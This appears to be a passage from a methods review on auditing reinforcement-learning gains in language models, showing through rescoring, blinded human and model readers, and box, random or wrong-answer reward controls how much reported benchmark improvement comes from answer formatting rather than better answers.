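Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, avoid comparing two different sets of questions by sorting each question according to which answers the extractor can read. They studied models that revise their own answers, so their two scores came from before and after a revision, but the arithmetic is the same for a base model and its trained successor. For the 1,000 questions above, it gives:

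| Extractor finds an answer from | Questions | Base model scored correct | Trained model scored correct | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both models | 600 | 420 | 500 | +8.0 points |
| the trained model only | 350 | 0 | 184 | +18.4 points |
| the base model only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither model | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 684 | +26.4 points |

The contributions always add up to the gain, but only the 8.0 points in the first row come from answers that the auditor can compare directly. On the same data, the midpoint formula attributed just 1.55 points to correctness.

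The 18.4 points are ambiguous because nobody knows what the base model would have answered. The real gain is 8.0 points if the base model had the right answer to all 184 questions but failed to state it readably, and 26.4 points if it had none of them right. Chen and colleagues use bounds of this kind, but the real gain could be below 8.0 points, because the base model might also have had right answers to some of the 166 questions in that row that the trained model got wrong.

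Chen and colleagues point out that the first row also has a selection problem. Training affects which questions have two readable answers, so the improvement on those questions may not apply to the rest of the test.

Another option is to group the questions by the base model's output alone. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* did this for 4,499 MATH problems. On the 3,831 problems where the base model had boxed an answer, the trained model did slightly worse, which lowered the overall score by 0.24 points. The other 668 problems added 2.75 points under a strict scorer and 1.49 under one that also accepted unboxed answers. The total gain was 2.51 points under strict scoring and 1.26 under lenient scoring, so format accounted for about 50% of the strict gain.

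All of the gain came from problems where the base model had boxed nothing. Part of the remaining 1.49 points may come from outputs cut off at the token limit, because the lenient scorer did not check those for unboxed answers. If the models sampled their answers at random, chance could also explain some of the pattern, since a second run of the base model would box some answers that the first run did not.

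To check whether a model had reached an answer but not stated it, an auditor can prompt the model to complete its saved output. Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to saved outputs and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. As a control, they did the same to outputs that already contained a readable answer, and they trusted the method only if it reproduced that answer at least 90% of the time.

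A stricter test kept the saved reasoning and let the model add only an option letter or, for numeric questions, a number. If unreadable answers caused most of the change in score, this should shrink the change towards the one measured on questions where both answers were readable. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the gap between the two changes closed by a median of 71%. Some of the gap remained in the two cases with the largest effects. Forcing an answer is a new request, so a model may give an answer that it had not reached when it stopped writing.

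### Strict gain, lenient gain and the gap between them

Chang and colleagues describe the format split in terms of a strict and a lenient scorer. For each model, let the gap be its lenient accuracy minus its strict accuracy. Strict accuracy is then lenient accuracy minus the gap, and subtracting the base model's figures from the trained model's gives

strict gain = (base model's gap − trained model's gap) + lenient gain.

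If the harness uses the strict scorer and the fixed extractor is the lenient scorer, the format gain equals the amount by which the gap between their scores narrows. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, rewarding correct answers that came after four hash marks.

| Scores on 1,319 test problems | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
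| Strict scorer | 11.07% | 75.36% | +64.29 points |
| Lenient scorer | 70.74% | 75.36% | +4.62 points |
| Gap | 59.67 points | 0 | −59.67 points |

The strict gain of 64.29 points is 59.67 points of narrowing plus a lenient gain of 4.62. The format share is 93%.

The gap is easiest to interpret if the lenient scorer keeps the strict scorer's answer whenever there is one, as it did here, because the gap then consists only of credit for answers the strict scorer could not find. Otherwise, the two scorers may take different answers from the same output. Chang and colleagues give the example of a response with the correct answer, −50, in a box, followed by 50 after the hash marks. A lenient scorer that searches the whole response could mark it right even though the answer in the requested place is wrong.

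The equation holds for any two models and any two scorers, so it cannot show what caused the gain. When Chang and colleagues reworded the request for hash marks, the untrained model followed it far more often. The strict gain fell to 20.1 points, while the lenient gain stayed close to its earlier value, at 3.9 points. The format share fell from 93% to 80%, although the trained weights were the same.

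The equation also doesn't imply that training without any format requirement would have raised the lenient score by 4.62 points. Learning to write a final answer might help a model finish its reasoning, and a model that reasons better might commit to an answer more often. In both cases format and correctness change together, so subtraction can't separate cause from effect. Doing that requires an experiment that changes the training. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* gives the same warning about a Kitagawa split of death counts, which is arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism.

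### Combining many comparisons

An auditor with several models and benchmarks has to decide which results to combine. Lyu treats one model pair on one benchmark, with one prompt and one harness extractor, as a comparison, and pools the comparisons that meet two conditions:

- The reported gain is clearly positive, meaning that the lower end of its 95% interval is at least 2 points.
- The fixed extractor finds an answer in at least half of each model's outputs, and the two extraction rates are within 20 points of each other.

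The first condition ensures that there is a gain to split. It probably also raises the format share, since a large format gain makes a comparison more likely to qualify. Lyu's main share falls from 82% to 75% if every non-zero gain is included and the second condition still applies. The second condition is fairly loose, since the permissive extractor in the MMLU example would pass it with rates 19.4 points apart.

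The format share across several comparisons should be calculated as the total format gain divided by the total reported gain. Suppose one comparison has a reported gain of 20 points, of which 16 are format gain, and another has a reported gain of 0.5 points and a format gain of −2. Their format shares are 80% and −400%, which average to a meaningless −160%. Dividing the totals gives 14/20.5, or 68%. This gives more weight to comparisons with large reported gains, so it describes the total gain rather than the typical comparison.

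Gains of exactly zero are still a problem even then. Lyu found four among the comparisons that met the second condition. Their format gains totaled 32 points, so including them would increase the numerator without changing the denominator.

Medical researchers have the same trouble when they calculate what share of an effect passes through an intermediate cause. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that this share can fall below zero or rise above one, and that it can look large when the effects are too small to matter. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, the total effect on one liver enzyme was −0.0019 and the indirect effect was −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total gives 174%, but the paper's estimate from repeated draws was 38%, with an interval from −66% to 77%. *The effect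 of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* handles unstable ratios by averaging the two effects before dividing, much as Lyu adds before dividing.

A format share above 100% means that the harness measured a gain where the fixed extractor measured a loss. On MMLU-Pro with the plain prompt, a box-only extractor gave Qwen2.5-7B's successor a gain of 25.2 points and the fixed extractor gave it −1.6, for a share of 106%. The trained model may have become slightly worse, but the fixed extractor also found answers in only 69.0% of its outputs, compared with 80.4% of the base model's. Lyu kept the six of 46 pooled comparisons that had shares above 100%, because removing comparisons based on their shares would bias the result. A negative share means that the harness understated the gain, as the flexible GSM8K rules did.

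Resampling shows how much the share depends on the choice of questions. The auditor draws 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates both gains and the share. The middle 95% of the shares from 10,000 draws form a 95% interval. The auditor should use each draw for every comparison on that benchmark, because the extractors all score the same outputs. With only one comparison, an interval for the format gain in points is safer than one for the share, because it doesn't require division.

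These intervals don't cover differences between models or benchmarks, which Lyu examined by leaving out one model pair or benchmark at a time. Comparisons also may not be fully independent. The two box-only extractors supplied 35 of the 46, so the pooled share depends largely on one rule.

### Checking the extractor with blinded readers

The person who writes a fixed extractor may favour one model without meaning to. A sample of outputs read by people, or by language models that share no code with the extractor, can expose this. For each model, let the extractor's net error be the share of outputs that it wrongly marks correct minus the share that it wrongly marks incorrect. Chang and colleagues show that

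extractor's gain − readers' gain = net error on the trained model − net error on the base model.

Suppose the extractor misses correct answers in 12% of the base model's outputs and 3% of the trained model's, and marks wrong answers correct in 1% of each. It then scores the base model 11 points too low and the trained model 2 points too low. This overstates the gain by 9 points, which an overall error rate for both models would not reveal.

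For each set of base-model outputs, Lyu drew 80 questions at random and collected the answers that the base model and the models trained from it gave to those questions. Lyu then gave each answer a random label, shuffled them all, and divided them into batches of ten. The language-model readers saw each batch in a fresh session, so they could not use earlier batches to work out which model had written which answer.

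On the 80 sampled ARC-Challenge questions, the fixed extractor measured a gain of 7.5 points and the readers measured none. Subtracting this 7.5-point error from the full-test gain of 9.8 points gives a corrected gain of 2.3 points, which would raise the format share from 68% to about 92%. The correction is rough because it is based on only 80 questions.

Before drawing the sample, Lyu also wrote down what would count as agreement. The readers' share had to be within 5 points of the fixed extractor's, and the 95% interval for the difference had to lie between −10 and +10 points. A difference of more than 5 points whose interval excluded zero would count as disagreement, and any other result as inconclusive. Without such a rule, it is easy to treat any two similar numbers as confirmation.

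Chang and colleagues used human readers. Two annotators from outside the research team first independently recorded which answer each response committed to, if any. They saw the question and the full response but not the correct answer, the model's identity or any scorer's verdict. Only after both had submitted their records did they see the correct answers and judge whether the recorded answers matched. This order keeps a reader from searching a confused response for the right number. A third person, who also did not know which model had written each response, settled disagreements. That person also rechecked 58 responses on which the annotators had agreed and changed two labels.

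Chang and colleagues sampled 625 outputs. They grouped the outputs by which scorers had marked them correct, then took at most 30 from each group on GSM8K and at most 20 on MATH500. Disagreements between scorers are rare but informative, and a simple random sample would include few of them. The researchers weighted each label in proportion to the size of its group, so that oversampling the rare cases did not distort the total.

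Chang and colleagues counted responses that remained ambiguous as wrong for the lower estimate of accuracy and as right for the upper one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this put the human-judged gain between 2.1 and 4.8 points. But the annotators had read only 105 of its responses from before training and 61 from after, and the 95% interval, which accounts for sampling error, ran from −27 to +30 points. A check of this size is enough to show that a strict gain of 64 points is mostly format, but not to establish whether a remaining gain of 4 or 5 points is real.

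## How much of the gain was format in the models that have been rescored

Only a few studies have rescored the same outputs from before and after training. Lyu's study is the main evidence on out-of-domain tests, and it covers models that other people trained and released. The other studies mostly tested models on mathematics, which the models had been trained on.

### Four trained models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge

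Lyu looked for models that developers had trained by RLVR from a public base model, with no fine-tuning on example answers in between. The main study has seven such pairs of base and trained models, from three releases. The pairs include only five base models, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each appear in two pairs.

Four of the seven pairs had a clear out-of-domain gain to split between format and reasoning. Two start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. All four trained models come from SimpleRL-Zoo or from SimpleRL-Zero, a release by the same group. The DeepSeek-Math-7B pair showed no clear gain where the fixed extractor could read both models' answers. Both pairs based on Qwen2.5-1.5B could not be used because that base model almost never finished its answers within the token limit.

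On the three benchmarks, the average gain for these four pairs was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format share is therefore 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. The share is between 81% and 84% on each benchmark, and the format gain was positive in all 46 comparisons behind the total. But the Mistral pair supplied only two of those comparisons, and the Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the reported gain, so the result is mainly about two Qwen base models.

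The gain disappears because training made the models put more of their answers in boxes. Boxes appeared in 26.6% of the base models' readable outputs and 58.3% of the trained models'. Nearly all of the base models' other answers came after "the answer is" or "Answer:", which a box-only extractor doesn't detect.

On MATH500 and GSM8K, two mathematics tests with free-form answers, 96% to 97% of readable outputs from both kinds of model contained a box, so training could move very few answers into boxes. Where the box-only extractors measured a clear gain, it averaged 9.7 points, compared with 9.6 under the fixed extractor. By this measure, the models improved more than twice as much at mathematics as on the out-of-domain tests.

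If boxing causes the format gain, the format share might be higher where training increased boxing the most. But Lyu found no such relation across 20 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt (the correlation was −0.03). The share may be a poor measure for this test, because more boxing raises both the format gain and the reported gain, so the ratio between them need not change much.

### Which choices change the 82%

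Lyu repeated the analysis with one choice changed at a time, and the share of the gain attributed to format stayed between 75% and 87%. Leaving out any one model pair, benchmark or harness extractor changed the share by at most 3.2 percentage points. Loosening or tightening the condition on extraction rates gave shares from 79% to 82%.

When the independent language-model readers replaced the fixed extractor, format's share of the gain was 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%. This check was inconclusive by the rule Lyu had written down in advance. The readers' share was about 5 points lower than the fixed extractor's, but the interval for that difference ran from about 13 points lower to 3 points higher. The disagreement is small in terms of accuracy, since the readers' share implies that the trained models' answers improved by about 5.1 points instead of 4.0.

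The harness extractor matters much more, though this is mostly not visible in the 75% to 87% range. Leaving out the MATH extractor alone changes little, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor also looks only for a boxed answer, but leaving out both reduces the study to 11 comparisons and the share to 63%. The table shows the three extractors that supplied nearly all the comparisons. The average gains follow from Lyu's totals and shares.

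| Harness extractor | Comparisons with a clear gain, out of 25 | Average gain it measured | Average gain under the fixed extractor | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | 18 | 28.1 points | 4.1 points | 85% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 17 | 24.4 points | 4.0 points | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 9 | 10.8 points | 4.7 points | 56% |

Qwen2.5-Math's extractor also looks for letters in the text, so it misses fewer of the base models' answers. With this extractor, only nine of the 25 comparisons showed a clear gain, and the format share in those nine was 56%. The remaining gain is still between 4 and 5 points in every row, which makes it a better guide than the format share to what these models learned. The format share depends as much on the harness as on the training, so the 82% can't be assumed to hold for results from a different extractor.

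The typical gain is probably below even 4 points, because Lyu pooled only the comparisons in which a harness extractor had measured a clear gain. The paper's totals for all 25 readable combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt give an average fixed-extractor gain of about 1.6 points.

### Where the format share was small

The prompt can change the format share for a single pair of models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor had format shares of 88% and 86% on MMLU under the two prompts of the main study. In Lyu's earlier pilot, the share for the same pair and benchmark was 31% (interval 8% to 54%). The pilot replaced the model's default system message with a request for a boxed letter and allowed half as many tokens as the main study.

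Most of the gain that remained there came from stating an answer more often, which the format share does not include. The pilot would also have failed the main study's condition on extraction rates by one point. Lyu set that condition after the pilot, but did so because of a problem with free-form answers.

Format accounted for much less of the gain in a larger model, which its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, an openly published reinforcement learning recipe. Format's share of the gain was 2.1%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Over nine comparisons, the average gain was 10.4 points with the harness extractors and 10.2 with the fixed extractor. Before generating any outputs from the original and trained models, Lyu had decided to leave this pair out of the pooled result and had written down that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters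 or fewer.

When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model boxed its answer in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the base models of the four smaller pairs. A box-only extractor could therefore read nearly all of the 32B base model's answers. The measured gain was 6.4 points with that extractor, close to the 5.8 points with the fixed extractor.

The plain prompt accounted for 86% of this pair's reported gain. Format's low share of the gain under that prompt was partly a coincidence, because the MATH extractor and the fixed extractor measured similar gains from different sets of answers. Only 1.1% of the base model's outputs and 14.8% of the trained model's contained a box. The MATH extractor found answers in at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 19% of the trained model's, so its gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came from a small minority of answers. The fixed extractor read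 most outputs from both models and measured gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points.

A format share near zero therefore doesn't prove that the harness parsed the outputs correctly. There is firmer evidence that the 32B model gained about 10 points under the fixed extractor, more than twice as much as the 7B models. The 32B pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and developer, so we can't tell from one result which of these caused the larger gain. Lyu also tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from SimpleRL-Zoo, but it had only three usable comparisons, fewer than the preset minimum of five.

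It is also unclear whether the format gain has anything to do with transfer. The tests where format's share of the gain was high are both out-of-domain and multiple-choice, and Lyu could not separate the two properties. On multiple-choice mathematics, format's share was 72% in the ten comparisons with a clear gain but 20% when Lyu included every readable comparison. On out-of-domain questions with free-form answers, only two comparisons had a clear gain. Training a model to box numbers may mainly teach it to box letters too, whatever the subject of the question.

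### How format can produce a false loss

Training can also move answers to places that an extractor doesn't search. In the small Llama-3.1-8B pilot described earlier, the fixed extractor found answers in 90% of the base model's ARC-Challenge outputs but only 68% of the trained model's. On MMLU, the rate fell from 70% to 38%. The rate didn't fall for any Qwen pair.

Depending on the extractor, the measured change on the 100 questions from these two benchmarks ranged from a 19-point loss (95% interval −31 to −8) to a 5-point gain (95% interval 1 to 10). A researcher could therefore publish a statistically significant loss or gain from the same outputs. Accuracy barely changed where the fixed extractor found an answer.

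This also shows a limit of the fixed extractor. It looks for answers in both boxes and text, but a model can still learn to answer in a way the extractor misses. Lyu's condition on extraction rates excluded this pair from the main result. Without that condition, the pilot would have looked like evidence that mathematics training damages general knowledge.

### The same test before and after mathematics training

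Chang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained the models themselves and used the same questions, prompts and sampling settings before and after training. They started with four instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests. They trained each model for 100 steps on GSM8K problems, rewarding a correct number after four hash marks, and then scored it on the GSM8K test. This test is in-domain, so it shows how large a format gain can be but not whether any gain transferred to other domains.

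| Starting model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 points | 4.6 points | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 points | 5.2 points | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 points | −0.2 points | 101% |
| OLMo-2-7B, average of three training runs | 65.6% | 85.5% | 19.9 points | 4.2 points | 79% |

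Qwen2.5-7B had little left to learn from this training. Chang and colleagues also scored the outputs with Math-Verify, a program that searches the whole response and checks whether mathematical expressions are equal. The model scored 91.6% on this measure both before and after training. Two more training runs produced gains of 0.2 and 0.7 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The strict scorer measured gains of about 14 points each time.

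Format accounted for even more of the gain on 500 newly written arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.4% before training and 98.4% after with the strict scorer, a gain of 87 points. With Math-Verify, it scored 98.0% before and 98.4% after. The model could already do the arithmetic, and training taught it to put the result after the hash marks.

OLMo-2-7B did improve beyond format. With random sampling, Math-Verify measured a gain of 3.5 to 4.4 points in all three training runs, and each interval excluded zero. When the models instead chose the most likely token each time, the lenient gains fell to 3.2, 1.8 and 1.9 points, and the intervals for the two smaller gains reached zero. Part of the improvement may therefore be that the trained models answer more reliably under random sampling, which lowered the untrained model's lenient accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered the trained models'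 accuracy by less or not at all.

### What a better prompt leaves

Besides the reworded request, Chang and colleagues tried a prompt with one worked example. The table shows the gains for the two smallest models.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B, strict gain | Qwen2.5-1.5B, lenient gain | SmolLM2-1.7B, strict gain | SmolLM2-1.7B, lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 4.6 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
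| Reworded | 20.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| One worked example | 16.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Adding one example to the prompt cut the gap between untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's lenient and strict scores from 59.7 points to 13.2. The strict gain from training shrank by almost three quarters, but the lenient gain stayed near 4 points under every prompt, which makes the lenient gain more credible as an improvement in the answers.

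A gain in lenient score can still mislead, as with SmolLM2. Under the original prompt, training added about 5 points beyond format, bringing the lenient score to 42.9%. One worked example in the prompt gave the untrained model nearly all of that improvement, bringing its lenient score to 42.5%. Under both of the better prompts, the interval for SmolLM2's Math-Verify gain included zero.

Lenient scoring is a fair way to compare the existing outputs, but it can't show what the base model would have written with a better prompt. A remaining gain of 4 or 5 points therefore also needs checking with several prompts before anyone attributes it to reasoning.

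### What human readers found

As with Qwen2.5-1.5B, human readers checked too few SmolLM2 responses to measure the real gain. They put the improvement between 2.4 and 9.8 points, depending on how they counted ambiguous responses, with an interval from −20 to +24.

The difference between the strict gain and the human-judged gain is more certain. The lower end of its 95% interval was 34 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 points for SmolLM2. So the strict scores rose more than the answers improved, though these readings can't establish that the answers improved at all.

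In the third set of human readings, the strict score rose while the answers may have got worse. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B models on GSM8K and tested them on MATH500, again asking for an answer after hash marks. The strict score rose by 8.5 points, averaged over three training runs. The readers estimated that the accuracy of the models' final answers fell by 6.6 to 9.7 points, though the interval for the change, from −33 to +6, includes zero. Math-Verify also measured a loss of 7 to 11 points in each run.

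Part of the explanation is that GSM8K answers are plain numbers, and the trained models had learned to write only digits after the hash marks. One response correctly boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and then wrote 69 after the marks. In one training run, the results split as follows:

| Correct answers after the hash marks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 320 problems whose answer is zero or a positive whole number | 178 | 246 |
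| 180 other problems | 87 | 13 |
| All 500 problems | 265 | 259 |

The total barely moved because a large gain in one group cancelled a large loss in the other. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer instead, the Math-Verify scores of the three trained models stayed within 2 points of the untrained model's. The models could still do the mathematics, but a habit from training made them misreport some answers, so software that reads the hash marks would give its user the wrong answer in those cases.

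### Other small models, and longer training

Whether a model already followed the requested format also made a large difference in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), which tested small models that handle images and text. Before fine-tuning, LFM2-VL-1.6B had a strict score of 21.0% on GSM8K and a lenient score of 63.5%. After three kinds of fine-tuning, its lenient score was between 62.9% and 64.6%, so almost all of its gain came from following the format.

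Two newer models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, already gave readable answers in 88% to 95% of their outputs, and their lenient scores rose by 4.6 and 3.8 points. Qwen2-VL-2B, another model that followed the format badly at the start, gained 8.3 points on the lenient score, so weak initial formatting does not rule out other progress. The lenient scorer took the last number in each output, so it may have credited some intermediate results.

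How much of the gain is format also depends on the length of training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. A short run raised its strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of outputs with the required answer tag from 9.2% to 53.3%, but its lenient score changed much less. They then trained it for 2,000 more steps from the point where progress seemed to have stopped. The lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of outputs now had the tag.

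In this experiment, the model learned the format first and improved its answers more slowly. Chang and colleagues also found that gains under lenient scoring grew with longer training. The format gain stops growing once nearly every answer is readable, so audits of short runs may overstate format's share of the gain in models trained much longer.

### The same split in self-correction

A format gain can appear without any change to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues found this in self-correction, where a model reviews and may revise its own answer without outside feedback. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU by revising its answers. Less than 1 point of that came from questions with a readable answer both before and after the revision. The rest came from questions where only the revised answer was readable.

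In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, format usually had a larger effect than changed answers, by a median of 5.5 points. Changing the prompt could also reverse the apparent effect of revision. Revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points under prompts that often led to cut-off answers, but to raise it by 8.0 points after Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts.

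One exception was Qwen3.5-4B on TriviaQA, a quiz with short written answers. The model gained 3.3 points from revision, and 3.0 of those came from questions with two readable answers.

The problem also appears in much larger models. Chen and colleagues ran five tests on two of them, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, and measured apparent gains of 8.0 to 27.5 points. In all five tests, the net gain was zero on questions where both answers were readable. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, possibly because the models wrote at length and ran out of tokens. With so many answers missing, the tests can't rule out real corrections on those questions, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

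### How often gains are mostly format

Nobody has measured how often the gain behind a published transfer claim comes mostly from format. Measuring this would require a representative sample of claims and the outputs behind each one. Lyu generated new outputs from a small set of released models, and the other researchers mostly trained their own. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and belong to families that newer ones have replaced.

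Lyu tested only models whose reinforcement learning started directly from a base model, which narrows the evidence further. Twelve other candidates failed this requirement, almost all because their developers had first fine-tuned them on instructions or on a stronger model's solutions. Many strong reasoning models are trained this way, and they may already follow answer formats well before reinforcement learning begins, which would leave less room for a format gain.

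In the rescored models, format made up most of the measured gain when the starting model often gave answers outside the expected format and the scorer therefore missed them. This happened in two Qwen base models on out-of-domain tests and in several small instruction-tuned models on mathematics. The format gain was small when the starting model already used the expected format, as the 32B model did when prompted to box its answers. The gain not due to format ranged from about zero for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K to about 10 points for the 32B model on out-of-domain tests.

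This pattern lets readers put an upper limit on the format gain in a new claim, using only the harness's extraction rate on the base model. Suppose the fixed extractor keeps every answer the harness finds and adds answers only where the harness found none. It can then raise the base model's score by at most the share of outputs in which the harness found no answer. The format gain can't be larger than that share, because the fixed extractor can't lower the trained model's score.

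If the harness found answers in 95% of the base model's outputs, format can explain at most 5 points of the gain. At least 15 points of a 20-point gain would then come from something else, such as better answers or a prompt that lowered the base model's score. But the MATH extractor found answers in 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's out-of-domain outputs, so format could in principle have produced a gain of up to 71 points there.

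## Control runs that train the format without the content

Rescoring can show how much of a gain comes from where a model puts its answers, but not what the model needed in order to improve. Researchers can test that with a control run, which repeats the training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. The base model, training questions and number of steps stay the same. The control run might reward any boxed answer, right or wrong, or reward answers at random.

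If the control gives most of the gain, the gain is weak evidence that the model learned to reason from the correct answers. Suppose mathematics training raises a law score from 40% to 52%, and the same training with a reward for any boxed answer raises it to 50%. Then

control share = control gain / gain with correct-answer rewards = 10/12 = 83%.

The control share compares two trained models, whereas the format share compares two extractors on the same outputs. The two shares can differ widely because a reward for writing a box may also teach a model to finish its answers or to solve problems differently.

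### What a control for another domain needs

To test a claim that gains transfer from mathematics to law, the control model has to be trained on the mathematics problems and then tested on the law questions. The share of the gain that a control reproduces on a mathematics test is a poor estimate of the share it would reproduce on law, because base models often box nearly all their mathematics answers but far fewer of their multiple-choice answers.

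The control must also follow the format on the law test as reliably as the trained model does. If the harness extracts an answer from 95% of the trained model's outputs but only 70% of the control's, some of the remaining gap between their scores is due to format. Scoring both models with the fixed extractor as well as the harness's own would help show how much.

A coin-flip reward carries no information about either correctness or format. If a model improves with correct-answer rewards but not with coin flips, it may still have learned only the format that the correct-answer rewards required. A box reward can test that possibility, but it is a less pure control because it can favour correct answers even though no program checks them. This would happen if, for example, 60% of a model's boxed answers were right, compared with 30% of its other outputs, many of which never reach an answer.

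Most of the available experiments trained and tested models on mathematics. They show how much of a gain in mathematics a control run can reproduce, but not how much of a gain in other domains it would reproduce.

### Rewarding boxes, wrong answers and coin flips

The best-known controls are in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They ran the same training with five different rewards. The format reward went to any response with a non-empty box. The random reward went to each response with 50% probability. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

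The published gains on MATH500 changed between versions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quoted the May 2025 abstract, and the second column comes from the June 2025 version.

| What the reward went to | Gain, May 2025 | Gain, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 26.5 points | 27.1 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.6 points | 24.1 points |
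| Responses picked at random | 21.4 points | 21.4 points |
| Any boxed answer | 16.4 points | 13.8 points |

The main figure showed results after 150 steps in the earlier version and after 300 in the June version, which may explain some of the change. But the June paper also has a breakdown of single models at step 150, where the format-trained model scored 71.4%, a gain of 22.0 points. The control share for the format reward is 47%, 57% or 76%, depending on which figures a reader uses. In the breakdown, the format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the random reward at step 150, but 7.6 points behind it by step 300. A control share from a single checkpoint can therefore mislead, and an auditor should compare full training curves. The revised abstract of February 2026 no longer gives a figure for the format reward.

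All these gains start from the disputed base score of 49.4%, so part of every row may come from a poor prompt.

The share of the gain that the control runs reproduced also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the format reward raised the score by 10.3 points and the random and incorrect rewards each raised it by 10.2, about two thirds of the 15.3-point gain from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the weaker rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better.

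Other model families mostly did not improve with the control rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with most of the rewards, but OLMo2-7B gained only when correct answers were rewarded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from rewards that carried information about the right answer and got worse with the others. The OLMo2 gain is better evidence of learning from correct answers than the Qwen gain, because neither rewarding boxed answers nor rewarding at random reproduced it. Shao and colleagues concluded that researchers should test new reward methods on several model families, since many had relied on Qwen alone.

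### A reward for boxes changed how the model solved problems

Besides teaching Qwen2.5-Math-7B where to write its answer, the format reward made it write Python code more often. Before training, the model already got better results when it used code. The breakdown at step 150 groups the 500 problems by whether the model used code or only words before and after training.

| Method before → after | Format reward: problems | Format reward: accuracy | Correct-answer reward: problems | Correct-answer reward: accuracy |
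|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 314 | 60.8% → 67.5% | 165 | 63.6% → 72.1% |
| Code → words | 11 | 63.6% → 45.5% | 160 | 58.1% → 78.1% |
| Words → code | 152 | 23.7% → 78.3% | 72 | 27.8% → 77.8% |
| Words → words | 23 | 56.5% → 91.3% | 103 | 28.2% → 88.3% |

The format-trained model solved 110 more problems than the base model, and 83 of those came from the 152 problems on which it switched from words to code. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers that did not contain the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but correct-answer rewards still raised the score.

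This makes it unsafe to subtract the control's gain from the full gain and attribute the difference to reasoning. At step 150 the difference was 28.8 − 22.0 = 6.8 points, but the model trained on correct answers had not learned everything the format-trained model learned plus 6.8 points more. It used code on only 237 problems, compared with 466 for the format-trained model, and much of its improvement came from solving problems in words.

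### Why random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards should have no effect on average. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same question, so when a coin flip decides the reward, a correct answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gains.

The GRPO optimizer limits how far a round of training can change the probability of each token, which is called clipping. Shao and colleagues showed mathematically that clipping biases the average update even when the rewards are random. They argued that this bias favours what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code. When they disabled clipping in three different ways, none of the runs improved reliably over 650 steps, though these runs were unstable and some reached high scores by chance.

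*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. The alternative explanation is that the model already fits the task well. An accurate model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few of them and do less damage.

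The third explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen many of the MATH500 problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and format-only rewards shift the model from general reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. The small gains on AIME 2025 are consistent with this explanation, but also with the weaker rewards helping only on easier problems.

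### Random rewards as a measure of the starting model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Because the problems were new, the gains they found can't come from memorized test questions alone. They also used random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without any information about correct answers.

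The paper proves that the rewards carry no information about the answer key by comparing two hypothetical training runs with the same random draws but different keys. Because the reward never depends on the key, the model writes the same answers, receives the same rewards and ends with the same weights in both runs.

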